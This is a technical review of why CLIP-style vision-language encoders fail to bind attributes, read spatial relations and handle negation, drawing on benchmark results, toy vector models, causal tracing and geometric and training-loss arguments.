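CLIP's accuracy at detecting one wrong atom in a caption falls as the caption gets longer, reaching chance at 12 atoms. Simple dilution would produce this pattern. If a caption's vector is a sum of n equally weighted concepts, all of them in the picture, replacing one lowers the toy model's score by 1/n, which is 0.25 for four concepts but only 0.08 for twelve. Other influences on the score can easily mask a difference that small.

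Ma and colleagues report a similar decline for swapped atoms, but their data don't support it well. The scores for four and five atoms come from just 27 and 36 images. From six atoms upwards, CLIP's score varies between 15% and 23% without a clear trend. CLIP is therefore close to chance on swaps at nearly every length the test can measure.

The swapped captions are also unreliable. Human checkers judged only about 70% of them to be false of the image, against 92% of captions with a replaced atom. One published example turns "speaker beside pope" into "pope besides speaker", which is just as true. If such errors were randomly distributed, all five swapped captions would be false for only about one image in six, and a perfect reader who had to guess among the true captions would average about 49%. CLIP scores well below that, so it still fails the test, but its distance from a perfect score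 exaggerates the failure.

Stronger encoders don't seem to do much better on swaps. Across the models tested on eight-atom descriptions, accuracy at ordinary image classification explained 79% of the variation in scores on replaced atoms but 8% of the variation on swapped atoms. Ma and colleagues also found no clear benefit from larger models or training sets.

The last column of the table shows the opposite trend. When the competing images come from unrelated scenes, every additional atom helps to single out the right one, and the success rate nearly doubles between 4 and 12 atoms. Ma and colleagues add that short captions are often true of several images, so the scores at the top of the column understate performance. In a classifier, a long description excludes unrelated images better, but each detail counts for less, so an image that fails to match one detail may score almost as high as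 one that matches them all.

### Relational descriptions that survive flattening

An interpreter that recognizes the objects in a description but ignores how they are related still gives correct answers if no picture in the collection shows the same objects related differently. Ignoring the order of the objects also causes no errors when swapping them leaves the meaning unchanged, as in "a cup next to a plate."

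| Description | With the objects exchanged | What the interpreter still has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| a man riding a horse | almost never photographed | riding, as opposed to leading or feeding |
| a mug on a table | almost never photographed | "on", as opposed to "under" or "next to" |
| a cup next to a book | the same scene | "next to", as opposed to "on" |
| the dog behind the tree | common | "behind" and which object is behind |
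| a fork to the left of a knife | common | "left" and which object is on the left |

In the first two rows, the words allow only one plausible arrangement, so losing the direction does no harm. The kind of relation still matters, because many photographs show a man standing beside a horse. A verb such as "riding" helps because it changes people's posture in the picture, and encoders are fairly good at detecting actions. "On" is riskier because CLIP gives a mug under a table about as high a score as a mug on it. The description works only because few people photograph mugs on the floor.

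Symmetric relations such as "next to", "beside" and "near" still work for a different reason. Swapping the two objects leaves the description true, so the interpreter is right to give both versions the same score. This applies only to the relation, and the interpreter still misreads "a red cup next to a blue book" if it can't tell which object is red.

"The dog behind the tree" has neither protection, because dogs are commonly photographed both behind trees and in front of them. For a picture of a dog behind a tree, a person would accept "the tree is in front of the dog" and reject "the tree is behind the dog". An interpreter that relies on matching words favours the false sentence, which contains every word of the original, over the true paraphrase, which lacks "behind". Left and right are harder still, because mirroring a photograph reverses them and leaves everything else plausible. Even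 people may disagree about them. Kamath and colleagues point out that web captions sometimes use "left" from the viewer's perspective and sometimes from that of the person in the picture.

Only pictures that break the usual arrangement, like some in What's Up, can show whether an interpreter reads such a description or just recognizes its parts. To pass, the interpreter must score the ordinary picture higher than the strange one for the ordinary description, and lower for the reversed description. If only the ordinary description were tested, an encoder could pass by giving higher scores to familiar-looking pictures.

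Whether a description is safe can also depend on where the classifier is used. In family photographs, dogs seldom stand on tables, so an encoder can usually match "a dog under a table" correctly even if it largely ignores "under". It can't do this with photographs from a veterinary clinic, where dogs often stand on tables and only the preposition distinguishes the two arrangements.

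## Negation

Ignoring "no" does more harm than ignoring a word like "under". An interpreter that ignores "under" in "a mug under a table" still favors pictures with a mug and a table, and the right picture contains both. If it ignores "no" in "a beach with no people", it favors pictures with people, which the right picture must not contain.

The toy interpreter represents "beach" and "people" by orthogonal unit vectors b and p and ignores the other words, so "a beach with no people" has the vector (b + p)/√2. A picture of a beach with people has the same vector and scores 1.0. An empty beach has the vector b and scores only 0.71, so the interpreter ranks the picture that the description excludes above the one it describes. The description "a beach" would score the empty beach 1.0 and the beach with people 0.71, so adding "with no people" to make the description more precise reverses a correct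 ranking.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, call the tendency to treat "no X" as "X" affirmation bias. Giving "no" its own vector doesn't fix it. If that vector is orthogonal to the others, the crowded beach still scores higher than the empty one, 0.82 to 0.58. To read the negation correctly, the encoder has to subtract the excluded concept. With (b − p)/√2 as the text vector, where b is beach and p is people, the empty beach scores 0.71 and the crowded one 0.

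Deleting the excluded concept's direction from the text vector is only a partial remedy. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) describes an earlier method that does this as "limited to dilution rather than rejection". In the toy example, deleting p leaves "a beach", which scores 0.71 with both a beach with people and a beach with a dog. Subtracting p lowers the score to 0 for the beach with people and 0.5 for the beach with a dog.

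The bias also distorts the search for a description. When the examples are empty beaches, "a beach" scores 1.0, while the more accurate "a beach with no people" scores 0.71. For crowded beaches, the false description "a beach with no people" scores 1.0, as high as the true one.

### Ranking pictures by what they lack

A classifier with a single description ranks pictures by how well they match that one sentence. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of ranking in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, using CLIP ViT-B/32 and photographs from COCO. For the description "a X", where X is an object such as a dog, CLIP scored a photograph with the object above one without it 88% of the time. For "no X", it scored a photograph without the object above one with it 11.2% of the time.

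If CLIP treated "no X" the same as "a X", the second figure would be about 12%. Ranking the photographs by either description also gives almost the same order (rank correlation 0.94, where 1 means identical orders). Any threshold on "no dog" would therefore accept mainly pictures of dogs.

### NegBench

Alhamoud and colleagues built NegBench, a broad test of negation, from photographs, videos, chest X-rays and generated pictures. It has 79,239 examples in 18 task variations. For each picture, they chose objects that it contains and objects that it lacks but that often appear in similar scenes. A fork missing from a kitchen, for example, is a more useful case than a missing object that no one would expect there. They wrote captions from templates and had a language model rephrase most of them.

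In the retrieval task, the model must find a picture from its ordinary caption plus a statement that some object is absent. CLIP placed the right COCO photograph among its top five for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones. The drop is fairly small, probably because the original caption still describes the scene and most competing photographs don't match it. The drops were larger, up to 23.0 points, on generated pictures that come in pairs differing by one object.

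In the other main task, the model chooses among four captions for a picture. The correct caption may affirm an object, deny one, or do both. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, give CLIP ViT-B/32's scores for each type on COCO and on VOC2007, an older photo collection with 20 kinds of object:

| Form of the correct caption | COCO (%) | VOC2007 (%) |
|---|---|---|
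| "This image includes A" | 69.1 | 82.6 |
| "This image includes A but not B" | 39.3 | 59.0 |
| "This image does not include B" | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The VOC2007 figures agree with the 82% and 3% that Alhamoud and colleagues reported. Across all types, they report 39% for CLIP on COCO, the highest score in their main comparison. An appendix lists 16.3% for the same model, but *HANCLIP* (2026) reports 39.4% from a repeat of the test, which supports the higher figure.

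A score of 3% doesn't mean that CLIP understands the captions and chooses perversely. The format of the questions produces it. One VOC2007 question concerns a picture that apparently shows a motorbike and no person. The toy interpreter, which ignores "no", would score its options like this:

| Option, shortened | True? | Toy score |
|---|---|---|
| no person | yes | 0 |
| a person | no | 0 |
| a person but no motorbike | no | 0.71 |
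| no motorbike | no | 1.0 |

In a four-choice question with negated captions, the true caption says that an object is missing from the picture, and the most misleading false caption says this about an object that is there. A model that ignores "no" will therefore get nearly every such question wrong, while guessing would get a quarter of them right. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models tended to choose captions that denied the presence of an object in the picture.

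The toy model is too simple, however, to explain CLIP's results on the mixed captions. It would score "a motorbike but no person" 0.71 and again choose "no motorbike", but CLIP answered 39% of the mixed questions correctly on COCO and 59% on VOC2007.

Alhamoud and colleagues compared encoders with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters and found that the larger ones did no better on the four-way task. Two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2, also did not outperform plain CLIP.

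Two encoders trained on medical images, BioMedCLIP and CONCH, were tested on chest X-rays. Each first chose between two conditions, such as lung opacity and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), and then between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and the same sentence with "does not show". Accuracy was lower on the second task, by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH. CONCH was built for pathology, the study of tissue samples, so X-rays may not suit it, but that can't fully explain the drop because both tasks use X-rays.

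### Attributes with and without "not"

NegBench's photographs mainly test the absence of objects. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested attributes with CelebA, a collection of portraits labelled for 40 attributes. For each attribute, CLIP ViT-L/14 had to choose between two prompts, such as one describing a person "wearing glasses" and the same prompt with "not" before "wearing". Its average balanced accuracy was 60.8%. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the portraits with and without the attribute, so a model that always picked the same prompt would score 50%.

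The result shows some sensitivity to "not", but it is hard to interpret precisely because some attributes are subjective, such as "attractive", and some prompts are unnatural, such as "a photo of a not male". CLIP might have done badly on these attributes even with two affirmative prompts. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some labels are subjective. Their own encoder, retrained on negated captions, reached only 64.0%.

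They also found that only 2.91 million (0.70%) of the 414 million captions in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train many CLIP-type encoders, contain a negating word such as "no", "not" or "without". The shares in two larger collections are similar, at 0.75% and 0.93%. Many of these negations have nothing to do with the picture, so the encoder can't learn from them what an image looks like when an object is absent. For example, the caption of a photograph of spare ribs includes "You will NOT fail with this technique", and another caption is about changing a car battery "WITHOUT losing settings".

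### Does the text encoder register "no"?

CLIP could fail on negation because its text encoder loses the "no", or because the "no" reaches the text vector but has too little effect on the score. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024), in *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, looked for the negation inside the text encoder. They used about 490 items from VALSE, a benchmark in which the model chooses between captions such as "There are no people" and "There are people". CLIP chose the correct caption for about 69% of them.

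Their method, causal tracing, runs the text encoder on both captions and saves its internal activations. It then runs the encoder on the affirmative caption again, but replaces the activation at one word and one layer with the activation from the negated caption. If the match score moves towards that of the negated caption, the replaced activation carries information about the negation. The size of the effect is

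$$\text{CTE} = \frac{S_{\text{affirmative}} - S_{\text{replaced}}}{S_{\text{affirmative}} - S_{\text{negated}}}$$

where each S is the score of the image with that version of the caption. A value of 1 means that this single activation reproduces the entire effect of adding "no".

In the first three layers, the effect is concentrated at the word "no". At layer 4 it moves to the last two positions, the full stop and the end-of-text marker. From layer 8 on, it is concentrated at the end-of-text marker, from which CLIP makes its text vector. Attention heads pass information between words, and one in layer 4 links the full stop to "no", which fits this path.

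The tracing covers only items that CLIP answered correctly by a clear margin, so it can't show what goes wrong in the others. But attention to "no" was much the same whether CLIP answered correctly or not, and its strength had almost no correlation with the result. Object size mattered more. Among pictures that show the object named in the caption, accuracy rose to 85% when the object filled at least a tenth of the picture. Some errors that look like failures of negation may therefore occur because CLIP doesn't detect a small object.

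In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the negated captions from the originals using the text encoder's activations at the end-of-text token. With activations from layer 4, the classifier was at least 99% accurate for all three versions of CLIP they tested.

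This seems to contradict Alhamoud and colleagues, who plotted the vectors of affirmative and negated captions and saw them overlap. But their plots show only the directions in which the vectors vary most, and negation may lie in a direction in which they vary less. *Not Just What's There* (2026) likewise finds each sentence close to its negation in CLIP's text space but describes the two as separable. The 99% figure measures only whether the classifier detected that a caption contained a negation, which doesn't require identifying what the caption negates.

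### Why the signal has so little effect

Alhamoud, Quantmeyer and Alshehri and their colleagues report very different scores for similar versions of CLIP: 3% on negated answers, 69% on VALSE and 11.2% when ranking photographs. A simple decomposition explains most of the difference. Let v_X be the vector of a caption that names an object, and let Δ be the change in the vector when the caption negates it. The score of the negated caption with an image u is then

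$$u \cdot v_{\text{not }X} = u \cdot v_X + u \cdot \Delta$$

Alshehri and colleagues measured Δ for CLIP. Its length is about 0.31, and it points in a similar direction for different objects (average cosine 0.62). On average, u · Δ is −0.017 for photographs that contain the object and +0.008 for those that don't, so negation moves the score in the right direction. When photographs are ranked by u · Δ alone, one without the object ranks above one with it 70% of the time.

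On VALSE, the model compares "no X" with "X" for the same picture. The term u · v_X appears in both scores and cancels, so the choice depends only on the sign of u · Δ, and an accuracy of about 69% is to be expected. When a classifier ranks different pictures against "no X", u · v_X doesn't cancel. It is higher for pictures that contain the object, and this difference outweighs the effect of Δ. The same happens in NegBench, where the false captions often deny a different object from the true one.

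Alshehri and colleagues then tried to strengthen the negation signal. They split the vector of "no X" into a part along the vector of "a X" and a remainder at right angles to it, and multiplied the remainder by larger and larger factors. The share of cases ranked correctly rose from 12% to about 66%. So CLIP's text vector contains a usable signal for a single negation, but even after amplification it is much less reliable than CLIP's detection of the object.

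The same treatment didn't work for "neither X nor Y". On its own, the remainder ranked pictures containing neither object first in only 17% of comparisons. It apparently encodes that both objects are prominent, so amplifying it makes the error worse. "Encoded but unused" therefore fairly describes simple negation in CLIP, but not "neither X nor Y".

### Steering along the negation direction

Sammani and colleagues intervened inside the text encoder instead. The weights of their linear classifier define a direction w, scaled to length one, that points from affirmative captions towards negated ones. When a query contains a negation, they replace the activation h at the end-of-text marker in every layer with

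$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, w$$

The best value of α was 0.13, which means mixing 13% of the negation direction into the activation. Larger values damaged the rest of the meaning. The method changes none of CLIP's weights, and finding w requires no images.

The method was tested on 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, and 25,000 photographs. It raised the share of queries with a correct top result from 44.9% to 54.3%. A second test used generated pictures for ten unusual queries, including "a book not made of paper", and the number with a correct top result rose from six to eight. Ten queries are too few to give that result much weight.

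Steering applies a fixed direction before the final text vector is computed, so later layers can still combine the stronger negation signal with the named object. The direction alone can't specify which object to exclude. Adding a fixed vector to the final text vector would raise or lower each picture's score by the same amount for every query. Even with steering, the top result was wrong for almost half of the short queries.

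Sammani and colleagues also criticize the usual retrieval score. Many COCO photographs are correct for a query about a clean, empty kitchen with no person, but the benchmark counts only one as correct. They therefore had a multimodal language model judge separately whether the scene in each retrieved picture fits the query and whether the excluded object is present.

| Encoder | Scene fits (%) | Scene fits and object absent (%) | Object absent when scene fits (%) |
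|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 47.2 | 40.3 | 85 |
| NegCLIP | 62.0 | 53.1 | 86 |

These figures are for the top result on NegBench's COCO queries, and the last column is the second divided by the first. Sammani and colleagues identify NegCLIP as the only encoder clearly better than CLIP, but almost all of its advantage comes from finding the right scene more often. When the scene is right, NegCLIP avoids the excluded object barely more often than CLIP does. Many pictures of the right scene would lack the object anyway, so CLIP's 85% doesn't show that it responds to the "no".

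Some older tests have the opposite flaw. Park and colleagues point out that every negated caption in CREPE's negation test is false, so a model can pass by rejecting any caption that contains "no". According to *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026), encoders tuned to reject false negations can do worse than plain CLIP on true negations.

### Absence, denial and contrast

A concept description can use negation to rule out an object ("a house without windows"), an attribute ("a car that is not red"), or a similar kind of thing ("a cup but not a mug"). Researchers have tested the first far more than the other two. In the table below, every row except the first gives results for a choice between two captions or two pictures, where chance is 50%.

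| What the description excludes | Test | CLIP (%) | SigLIP or SigLIP 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | Ranking photographs for "no X" | 11.2 | |
| One object | FACTOR-Bench, "no X" | 58.0 | 59.7 |
| Two objects | FACTOR-Bench, "neither X nor Y" | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| One of two objects | FACTOR-Bench, "X but not Y" | 66.0 | 68.8 |
| A facial attribute | CelebA | 60.8 | |
| An object, attribute, action or place | NegRefCOCOg | 57.7 | 61.6–63.2 |

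FACTOR-Bench, from Alshehri and colleagues, pairs a picture with two captions that differ in how they use the same objects. The last column gives SigLIP 2's scores on this benchmark. SigLIP 2 is much better than CLIP at ordinary retrieval, ranking the right COCO photograph in the top five for 73.5% of captions, compared with 55.3% for CLIP. But it is only slightly better at negation. In NegBench's four-way task, it scores 27.2% on COCO and 27.1% on VOC2007, both close to the 25% expected by chance. Better general matching has therefore improved negation very little, as Alhamoud and colleagues found for earlier models.

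NegRefCOCOg, from Park and colleagues, pairs each of 440 descriptions, such as "a man with a beard not riding an elephant", with two regions of one photograph that show the same kind of object. Three sizes of the original SigLIP scored between 61.6% and 63.2%, higher than the 11.2% for ranking photographs, possibly because the rest of the description often helps to identify the right region.

Pokhrel and colleagues note that verifying an object's absence isn't enough to handle other kinds of negation. To check "a skier not looking at the camera", the interpreter has to find the skier and determine where they are looking. Knowing whether there is a bowl isn't enough to check "a fruit not in a bowl". Five of the six settings in which they tested their method mainly involve absent objects.

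The "X but not Y" scores are also weak evidence of how encoders read "a cup but not a mug". In FACTOR-Bench, X and Y are separate kinds of object, such as a car and a bicycle, and the picture contains one without the other. Cups and mugs look alike, and the description is meant to distinguish them. If their vectors in the toy model have a cosine of 0.8, "a cup but not a mug" scores 0.95 with a picture of either. "A cup" alone would score 1.0 with the cup and 0.8 with the mug, which ranks them correctly.

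### Saying it affirmatively

A description can often avoid negation by naming what the picture shows instead. For example, "barefoot" can replace "not wearing shoes", and "clean-shaven" can replace "with no beard". If "empty" has a vector e in the toy model, and pictures of deserted beaches contain e, then "an empty beach" scores 1.0 with a deserted beach and 0.5 with a crowded one. No word in the description raises the score of pictures of people.

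A good substitute describes the same images as the original, at least within the collection the classifier will receive. If every car in the collection is red or blue, "a blue car" can replace "a car that is not red". If the cars come in ten colours, no single colour word is enough. "A paper cup" or "a teacup" may replace "a cup but not a mug", depending on which cups the collection contains.

The encoder also has to connect the substitute with something visible. "Empty" describes a state, and in CompoSET contrastive encoders almost never passed when only an object's state changed. An empty beach may be easier because it looks very different from a crowded one, but this has to be checked by comparing the scores for images of beaches with and without people. Words such as "windowless" are riskier because they still contain the name of the excluded object.

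Some exclusions have no natural substitute. Pokhrel and colleagues use the example of "a kitchen with no toaster". Reducing it to "a kitchen" removes the attraction to toasters, but a kitchen with a toaster now fits just as well. They therefore ask the encoder two affirmative questions, how well the picture matches "a kitchen" and how well it matches "a photo of a toaster", and combine the answers outside the encoder. Leaving out a factor that weakens the correction when the kitchen itself matches poorly, the score is

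$$s = s_{\text{kitchen}} + 0.3\,(c - s_{\text{toaster}})$$

The constant c is a reference level for the toaster score, estimated beforehand from other images. Stronger evidence of a toaster now lowers the description's score, as the subtraction did in the toy example. If a description contains only a negation, such as "no chair", the method reflects the evidence for a chair around a similar reference level, so strong evidence gives a low score.

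With a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, this raised accuracy on NegBench's four-way questions from 24.8% to 82.4% on COCO and from 27.6% to 93.0% on VOC2007. Those results rely partly on comparing the competing captions, which a classifier with one description doesn't have. Alshehri and colleagues tested a simpler rule without competing captions, which turned the score for "a X" into a probability p and used 1 − p for "no X". Photographs without the object then scored above those with it 88.7% of the time, instead of 11.2%.

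Like LABCLIP's matrix, such a rule is fixed in advance, so it keeps the text bottleneck. The encoder still can't read the negation, so another program has to find the "no" and work out what it applies to. The method is also limited by how well the encoder detects the excluded thing, so it is more promising for "no toaster" than for "not in a bowl".

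## Why the structure is not learned: geometry, training reward and data

CLIP's image and text vectors contain more information about the arrangement of a scene than their cosine similarity reflects. One explanation is that no set of unit vectors compared by cosine could get the arrangement right, so the interpreter would need a different way of scoring. The other is that suitable vectors exist but contrastive training gives an encoder almost no reward for finding them, so different training could be enough.

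### The geometric argument

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, imagine perfect encoders that can place every image and caption anywhere on the unit sphere. If even these encoders fail, no amount of training can help. The researchers list what the vectors would have to satisfy:

| Ability | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Content | A picture matches the name of an object it shows better than the name of one it lacks. Two pictures of a cube in different colours are closer to each other than to a picture of a sphere. |
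| Binding | A red cube matches "red" better than a blue cube does. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere has a different vector from one with the colours exchanged. |
| Spatial relations | Moving an object changes the vector. Pictures that share a location or relation are closer than pictures that don't. |
| Negation | "Not chair" is less similar to "chair" than to any other text, and a picture of a chair matches it worst. "Not chair" and "not penguin" are closer than "chair" and "penguin". |

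According to the abstract, no space can satisfy any two of these four at once. The proofs show only that the content conditions are incompatible with each of the other three.

The main step is a lemma about pictures of two objects. If u₁ and u₂ are the vectors for pictures of each object alone, the vector for both together must be their sum, scaled to length one:

$$u_{12} = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\lVert u_1 + u_2 \rVert}$$

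To derive this, Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector z that is as close as possible to the two objects in the picture and as far as possible from the other M − 2 objects:

$$\max_{\lVert z\rVert = 1}\; z\cdot u_1 + z\cdot u_2 - \sum_{j=3}^{M} z\cdot u_j \;=\; \max_{\lVert z\rVert = 1}\; z\cdot\Big(2u_1 + 2u_2 - \sum_{j=1}^{M} u_j\Big)$$

They take the last sum to be about zero, so the best z points in the direction of u₁ + u₂.

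They then add colours. Because a red cube should stay close to other cubes, they write its vector as (1 − δ) times the cube's vector plus p times the text vector for "red", where δ is small. For objects equally associated with both colours, such as a car and a ball, p is the same. By the lemma, the vector for a red cube and a blue sphere is then proportional to

$$(1-\delta)(u_{\text{cube}} + u_{\text{sphere}}) + p\,v_{\text{red}} + q\,v_{\text{blue}}$$

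Swapping the colours gives the same expression, which violates the binding condition. The perfect encoder has reduced to the toy interpreter, which adds up colours and shapes separately.

### The premises behind the contradiction

The sum of the parts in the lemma comes from the added optimization problem, which requires the best possible total instead of a correct ranking. The lemma doesn't follow from the content conditions, because they only require objects in the picture to score higher than absent ones, and many vectors achieve that.

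A small change to the toy interpreter shows that the conditions for content and binding are compatible. Keep the unit vectors r, b, c and s for red, blue, cube and sphere, and add a fifth direction w at right angles to them. Give the two pictures the vectors

$$u_{\pm} = \frac{r + b + c + s \pm 0.2\,w}{\sqrt{4.04}}$$

with the plus sign for a red cube and a blue sphere and the minus sign for the exchanged colours. Each picture scores 0.50 with "cube" and "sphere" and 0 with "cone". The pictures have a cosine of 0.98, so their vectors differ as required. If each caption has the same vector as its picture, the true caption scores 1.00 and the swapped one 0.98. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, the true caption gets a probability of 88%.

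The derivation has two other gaps. First, the sum of many unrelated unit vectors isn't close to zero. For 100 of them, its length is about 10, compared with about 2.8 for 2u₁ + 2u₂. The sum vanishes if the objects are spaced evenly around the origin, but that is an extra assumption. Second, the colour step assumes that "red" changes every object's vector in the same way. Kang and colleagues test this by adding random noise and find that the cosine between the exchanged pictures stays at approximately 1, although their binding condition only requires it to be below 1.

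The other two contradictions also depend on optimization problems. For spatial relations, the argument uses three pictures. The first shares a location with the second and a relation with the third. The optimization gives the second and third exactly opposite spatial components, so the first can't be close to both. But if every location and every relation has its own direction, at right angles to the rest, the three spatial components can be l₁ + r₁, l₁ + r₂ and l₂ + r₁, where l is a location and r a relation. The first then has a dot product of 1 with each of the others, as the conditions require.

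For negation, the optimization places "not chair" exactly opposite the picture of a chair. This makes the cosine between "not chair" and "not penguin" equal to the cosine between "chair" and "penguin", when it should be higher. A shared negation direction n avoids this. If "not chair" has the vector (n − chair)/√2, and "not penguin" is built the same way, their cosine is 0.5, while "chair" and "penguin" have a cosine of 0. "Not chair" has a cosine of −0.71 with "chair", the lowest of all. CLIP's own text vectors partly have this structure, since Alshehri and colleagues found that negation moves them in a similar direction for different objects.

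The lemma is more convincing as a description of CLIP than as a proof. Kang and colleagues measured the cosine between COCO photographs and the labels of the objects in them, and found that it fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, pictures of random noise were about as close to the labels as the photographs were. If an image's embedding were an equally weighted sum of object vectors, the cosine would also fall, from 0.71 with two objects to 0.35 with eight. But summing the vectors doesn't by itself lose the pairing of colours with objects, as long as each coloured object has its own vector.

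Their experiments don't settle the matter either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on synthetic scenes and separately trained a small network to score CLIP's joined image and text vectors. On What's Up, the test of spatial prepositions, these scored 25.5% and 25.4%, where chance is 25%. A convolutional network that received the cosine of every word with every image patch reached 62.6%. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that a repair has to give up single unit vectors. Yet a small transformer given the same grid of cosines reached only 29.4%, although the grid clearly contained the information. So a network's failure to learn from this training set is weak evidence that its input lacks the information.

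They also predict that transforming CLIP's vectors can't solve the problem, but LABCLIP solves it for simple scenes by applying a single matrix to the frozen text vectors.

### A possibility proof

Lo, in a single-author preprint, proves that vectors with the required properties exist, under his own version of the conditions. His proof uses two:

- **Constituent ranking:** the image of a scene scores the name of every object in it above the name of every absent object.
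- **Margin retrieval:** the image scores its own caption above the caption of any other scene, by at least some fixed amount γ > 0.

If vectors have N numbers and there are at least N + 2 kinds of object, both can hold for scenes of up to k objects exactly when k is at most N/2. The smaller versions of CLIP have N = 512, so their limit is 256 objects. A lack of dimensions therefore does not prevent an encoder from binding two colours to two objects.

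The construction places the object names on a curve where a hyperplane can separate any set of up to N/2 objects from the rest. Each scene therefore has a region of the sphere where every vector ranks that scene's objects first. Lo gives each scene a distinct point in its region and uses that point for both the image and the caption. Each image then scores 1 with its own caption and less than 1 with every other caption, including the swapped caption.

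Lo's binding condition is stricter than that of Kang and colleagues. It requires the true caption to score higher by a margin, whereas theirs only requires the two images to have different vectors. But Lo leaves out spatial relations, negation and the requirement that pictures of the same object stay close together. He lists that last requirement as a possible source of a new impossibility result. His proof therefore only partly answers the claim about binding, and doesn't address the other two claims.

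Because an image and its caption share a vector, each picture also scores highest among the pictures for its own caption. A classifier with one description makes the same comparison between images. But this result depends on the convention that a caption lists everything in the picture, which a class description such as "a red cube" doesn't do.

Lo analyses a rule for building scene vectors, because assigning them scene by scene doesn't explain how an encoder could handle a new scene. The rule gives every object and every attribute a random vector of +1s and −1s. Multiplying the vectors for "red" and "cube" entry by entry gives a vector for "red cube", and adding the vectors for all the pairs gives the scene vector. For k objects, the swap margin is close to 2/k. In simulations with vectors of 4,096 numbers, it was 0.9995 for two objects, 0.4999 for four and 0.2493 for eight.

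Under this rule, the product of an attribute vector and an object vector resembles neither of them, so a query for "a cube" doesn't match the red cube. Adding the object's own vector to each pair fixes this but halves the swap margin, to about 1/k. An encoder that has to detect objects and bind attributes must fit both kinds of information into a vector of fixed length.

### How little the training loss rewards binding

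If suitable vectors exist, CLIP may not use them because its training task hardly requires them, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed. When they shuffled the words of captions or the patches of images, most models still matched COCO and Flickr30k images with captions almost as well as before. Contrastive training is a similar matching task, so recognizing the objects is usually enough if the other captions in a batch describe different ones.

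Lo turns this idea into a bound. He uses a simplified loss in which each image has one true and one false caption:

$$\ell = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

Here m is the true caption's score minus the false one's. He takes any scorer S and builds a blind version of it, which gives all captions with the same words their average score. The blind version can't distinguish a caption from its swap. Its average loss exceeds that of S by at most

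$$(\pi + \pi_{c})\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}$$

The swap rate π is the share of false captions made by deliberately swapping words in the true one. The collision rate π_c is the chance that a randomly drawn caption contains the same words as the true one. Δ is the smallest margin by which the true caption outscores captions with different words, and R is the largest difference in S between captions with the same words.

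The proof has two cases. When the false caption has the same words as the true one, the blind version scores both captions equally, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.693. The original scorer's loss can't be below zero, so the blind version's loss is at most 0.693 higher. When the words differ, averaging shrinks the lead by at most 2R, which leaves a lead of at least Δ − 2R and keeps the loss below the exponential term.

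If the two rates add up to 0.001, the first term is 0.001 × 0.693, or about 0.0007. Guessing between two captions gives a loss of 0.693, so reading the arrangement lowers the loss by at most a thousandth of that, apart from the exponential term. The exponential term is about 0.00005 if Δ − 2R is 10, but about 0.007 if Δ − 2R is 5, which is ten times the first term. The bound also assumes that every caption with different words is easy to reject, which isn't realistic for web captions that differ by only a word or two.

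CLIP's loss compares each image with 32,768 captions instead of two, and Lo leaves that version open. If one caption in a million were a swap of the true one, about 3% of images would have such a caption in their batch, and reading the arrangement could lower the average loss for choosing captions by up to 0.02. That reduction is small compared with the loss of 10.4 from guessing, but much larger than the two-caption formula gives. However, collisions also include repeated captions and harmless reorderings, where binding does not help.

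Reversed binding, in which a scorer systematically prefers swapped captions, also adds little to the training loss. The extra loss is about the swap rate π times the average swap margin. With a swap rate of 0.001 and a margin of 0.02 in cosine, or 2 after CLIP's multiplier, that is 0.002. Training on ordinary captions therefore does little to prevent an encoder from preferring the wrong arrangement.

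These results do not prove that training must produce a blind encoder. Lo points out that the ideal solution, with unlimited capacity, does bind. The bound shows only that the loss favors this solution weakly, so other factors, such as limited capacity or early stopping, can determine the outcome. Which solution training reaches is still an open problem.

### Testing the reward explanation

If the lack of reward is the cause, training with more swapped captions should help. Lo reports a test of this on COCO from a companion study. Accuracy on swaps rose from 62% to 70% as the share of swaps among the false captions rose from none to all, while ordinary retrieval stayed about the same. The gain fits this explanation, but its size suggests that reward isn't the only obstacle, since the encoder still got 30% of the choices wrong when every false caption was a swap.

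Part of the rest may come from how encoders combine a colour with an object. Under the multiplication rule, a blue cube scores near zero as a match for "red cube". The companion study found that such partial matches scored about 0.17 in small networks that had learned their own rule. Like the fine-tuned CLIP in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, these networks did worse than chance on combinations absent from training.

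The training data also matter because if a colour and an object never occur together, the loss does not constrain the vector for that pair, and the result depends on the encoder's rule for combining them. Lo considered whether an encoder can in principle handle new pairs when no chain of training examples connects the colour with the object. In a simulation with the multiplication rule and a suitable way of scoring, accuracy on such pairs was 100%, provided that training had included the colour and the object separately. Missing pairs are therefore a serious problem for an encoder without a regular rule, but not necessarily for one that has learned such a rule.

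### Keeping paraphrases close

An interpreter should also give paraphrases similar scores, which pulls captions with the same words towards each other. Lo derives a limit from this. Take a reference caption that names the objects and colours without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". If a caption and its swap each have a cosine of at least 1 − δ with the reference, both lie within √(2δ) of it. The distance between them, and with it the swap margin M, is then at most

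$$M \le 2\sqrt{2\delta}$$

With δ = 0.02, the ceiling is 0.4, far above the 0.03 margin that is enough for CLIP to choose confidently. The ceiling would fall to 0.03 only if δ were about 0.0001.

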